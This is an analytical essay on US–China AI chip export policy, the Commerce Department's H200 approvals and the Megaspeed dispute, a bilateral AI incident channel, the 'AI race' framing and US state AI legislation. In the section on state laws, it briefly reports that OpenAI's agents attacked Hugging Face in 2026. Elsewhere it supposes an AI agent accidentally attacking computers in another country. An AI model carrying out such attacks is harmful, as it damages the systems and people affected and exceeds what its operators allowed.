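AI companies train their models on specialised chips, most from Nvidia, and the United States restricts which ones China can buy. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it allowed them again. According to Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, the Chinese government then told companies to stop buying H20s, citing security concerns. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, in return for 25% of the revenue.

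Bloomberg's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) describes the information officials had, based on one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations. They had concluded that a system built by the Chinese company Huawei performed as well as a similar Nvidia system with its newest chips, called Blackwell. They also thought Huawei could make a few million of its competing chips in 2026, while the US estimate in June had been only 200,000 for 2025. The options ranged from selling China nothing to selling it everything. Selling the H200 but not Blackwell would keep American customers about 18 months ahead and encourage Chinese developers to build on American technology.

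The decision makes sense as the choice of a single actor. If Huawei can supply China anyway, a ban protects little and gives Huawei the whole market. But this argument depends on an estimate of Huawei's output that had risen more than tenfold in six months, so better analysis could have been very valuable. If the lower June estimate was closer to the truth, a ban would have hurt China much more.

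But the administration went ahead even after it had reason to doubt its own argument. Four days after the announcement, David Sacks, the White House adviser who had championed the sales, said China was rejecting the H200 and that he was unsure the approach would work (Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025)). On 13 January the Commerce Department published a rule allowing the sales case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026)). Going ahead was not necessarily irrational, because the rule would do little harm if China bought few chips. Trump also had other things to gain. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) linked the decision to his wish to steady relations with Xi, and Freifeld and Alper of Reuters noted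 that China was restricting exports of rare earth minerals that American manufacturers need. If these reasons were enough for him to allow the sales, a more accurate estimate of Huawei's output would not have changed his mind.

The bureaucratic politics model focuses on what each participant wanted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months and met Trump privately days before the announcement. Sacks wanted to compete with Huawei in its home market, while security officials and their allies wanted tighter limits. Officials saw the H200 as a compromise between a full ban and selling Blackwell, according to The Express Tribune (2025).

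Congress objected to the sales. In January, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee that they would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026)). A week later the committee voted 42–2 for a bill to tighten control of such exports, although the White House opposed it (Roll Call, 2026). The Huawei assessment had been in the news for six weeks, so most of those 42 members had probably read about it, and ignorance of it doesn't explain why they disagreed with the president.

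### Who held the pen

After Trump made the main decision, Commerce Department officials decided how many chips to approve. The department both promotes American business and controls exports. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three unnamed people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May 2026 the bureau had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*).

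Critics pointed out that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies on a Pentagon list of Chinese military firms. But according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, only Tencent was on the list when Commerce approved its purchases, and its 150,000 chips were 17% of the total. The Pentagon formally listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June, after the approvals. It had briefly added all three in February before withdrawing them, so Commerce had a hint of the Pentagon's view.

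A dispute over Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, comes closer to testing what information can do. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and denies accusations that it passed restricted chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put the company on an export control list, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). In the spring, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly received a classified memo about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence suspected of spying for China (Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*). China's foreign ministry calls the accusation groundless.

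*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* published the story on 29 October and that Commerce listed Megaspeed on 23 November. If the account of the memo is right, the department's head knew about part of the problem for months, and the department acted only after the public knew too. That suggests an incentive constraint, because publicity gave the department more reason to act. However, the memo may have contained little about smuggling, and Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The timing also has other possible explanations. The Republicans had just lost both houses of Congress. Trump had indicated that he didn't want to offend China before visiting it, and he had now returned from meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November.

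The saying "where you stand depends on where you sit" fits Commerce reasonably well but Bessent badly. He was helping manage trade talks with China, which should have made him reluctant to upset Beijing, yet he wanted the tighter control. He also said Trump had made clear that China should get nothing above the H100, an older chip than the H200, which Trump had approved. Bessent, a senior cabinet member, had either misspoken or misunderstood the policy.

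Krasner's view of presidential power explains the two decisions better. Trump settled the H200 question himself, and Commerce got the outcome it wanted on Megaspeed while he was focused on other things. To influence the H200 decision, an analyst with a better estimate of Huawei's output would have needed to reach Trump. Evidence about Megaspeed had already reached four departments, but they couldn't act on it.

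American decisions only partly determined how many chips China got. None of the approved chips had shipped by May. After Beijing began to allow purchases, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, then stopped shipping the chips.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost the same except for the name of the talks. The White House uses Trump's term and calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". It said the two leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese State Council calls the talks the "AI Dialogue".

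Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings. If an AI agent built in one country accidentally attacked computers in the other, a message through the channel might stop officials from treating the attack as deliberate. Neither government would want to retaliate by mistake, so information could change a decision even if incentives stayed the same.

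The channel was easy to agree on because it requires neither side to give anything up. For the same reason, neither government can use it to learn whether the other is holding back on AI development. A country can report an accident and start a larger training run the next day. Sharing test methods is at most a first step. If the two governments are in an assurance game, they need inspections or some other way to see each other's progress.

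In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi's appeal is weak evidence that China would slow down. A country that is behind gains when the country ahead slows down, so he had reason to call for a slowdown whether or not he was worried. He also had reason to dislike Amodei's version of pacing, in which democracies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, because China would be helping to keep itself in second place.

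### Is the race a fiction?

Selling H200s to China is strange if only one country can win the AI race. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also believes in an AI arms race but reached the opposite conclusion to Trump's. He said China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell freely there (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)). Trump may have accepted Sacks's theory that sales would hold Huawei back. If not, he either did not fully believe that second place is worthless or cared more about trade.

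Some researchers think the belief in a race is itself a mistake. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it makes cooperation and careful debate harder and could start a real race in which developers would neglect safety. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a winner-takes-all race between the United States and China for superintelligence is largely an American story. China's government has put more emphasis on using AI throughout its economy, and American companies have used the story to oppose regulation. He warns that China could come to believe it too.

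An invented example shows how much this belief can matter. A government values winning at 100. If it races, it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs it 200, and otherwise a 70% chance of winning. If it paces itself, it causes no disaster but has only a 30% chance of winning. (The example ignores disasters that the rival might cause.)

- If coming second is worth nothing, racing is worth 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 200 = 43, and pacing is worth 30.
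- If coming second is worth 60, racing is worth 0.9 × 88 − 0.1 × 200 = 59.2, and pacing is worth 72.

The government races in the first case but not in the second, although the danger and the rival are the same. If it thinks second place is worthless, it will race unless the chance of disaster is above about 15%, but if it thinks second place is worth 60, it will race only when that chance is below about 6%. Persuading officials that they could live with coming second might therefore discourage racing as much as a far more alarming forecast would. Unlike the dispute over Huawei's chips, this question concerns what the race is for, so officials can't answer it from intelligence reports on China's progress alone.

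The main reply is that officials have to respond to what rivals do, however people describe it. Chinese and American companies are building competing models, Huawei is increasing its chip production, and Alibaba alone sought about 950,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD. If a large lead in AI brings a military advantage, a government that waits for proof that its rival wants superintelligence may act too late. A race that began with a mistake can also become real, as the missile race did after the United States overestimated the Soviet Union.

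This reply shows that the two countries are competing, but not that the winner takes everything. Alibaba may want chips to serve its customers, which fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's picture. Beijing's decisions on chips also support him a little. A government that thought it was in a sprint to superintelligence would probably have taken every H20 and H200 it could get, but China's leaders turned many down, apparently to help Huawei and reduce their dependence on American suppliers. They could still be in a longer race, though, in which making their own chips matters more than avoiding a year's delay.

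If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American officials overestimate what they would lose by holding back, so better information about China could make them more willing to do so, even though the obstacle looks like one of incentives. But the belief may be hard to correct because it is useful to the people who hold it. When the White House proposed a light national standard for AI in March 2026, the head of a technology trade group praised it for underscoring "the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership".

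### Laws that companies opposed

American states have been more willing than the federal government to regulate AI, and New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, about a week after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The act requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It passed despite industry lobbying, but the lobbying probably weakened it, since Hochul insisted on changes including much lower fines. The legislature voted a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the incidents of 2026 can't explain why it acted.

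Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a tech trade group had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). White House pressure was more effective in Utah, where a frontier AI bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have had other reasons to choose him, but opposing the president on AI evidently didn't stop him from winning.

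By November, public opinion on AI had become hard to ignore. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). These results are weak evidence of how many voters fear an AI catastrophe, since people also object to data centres because of electricity bills and water use.

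The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, gives some idea of whether facts or votes matter more. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. One clause would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. The attack on Hugging Face had just become public, and Amodei called for pacing in September, but the clause did not change. The Democrats won both houses on 3 November, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws in force.

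Trahan had learned little about state laws in those two weeks, but she had gained a much stronger bargaining position. The new facts may still have influenced what she asked for. Her revised bill would also make companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build more capable AI, a danger the companies had made prominent in September. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law at the start of December. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Trump could veto any bill he thought would help China win.
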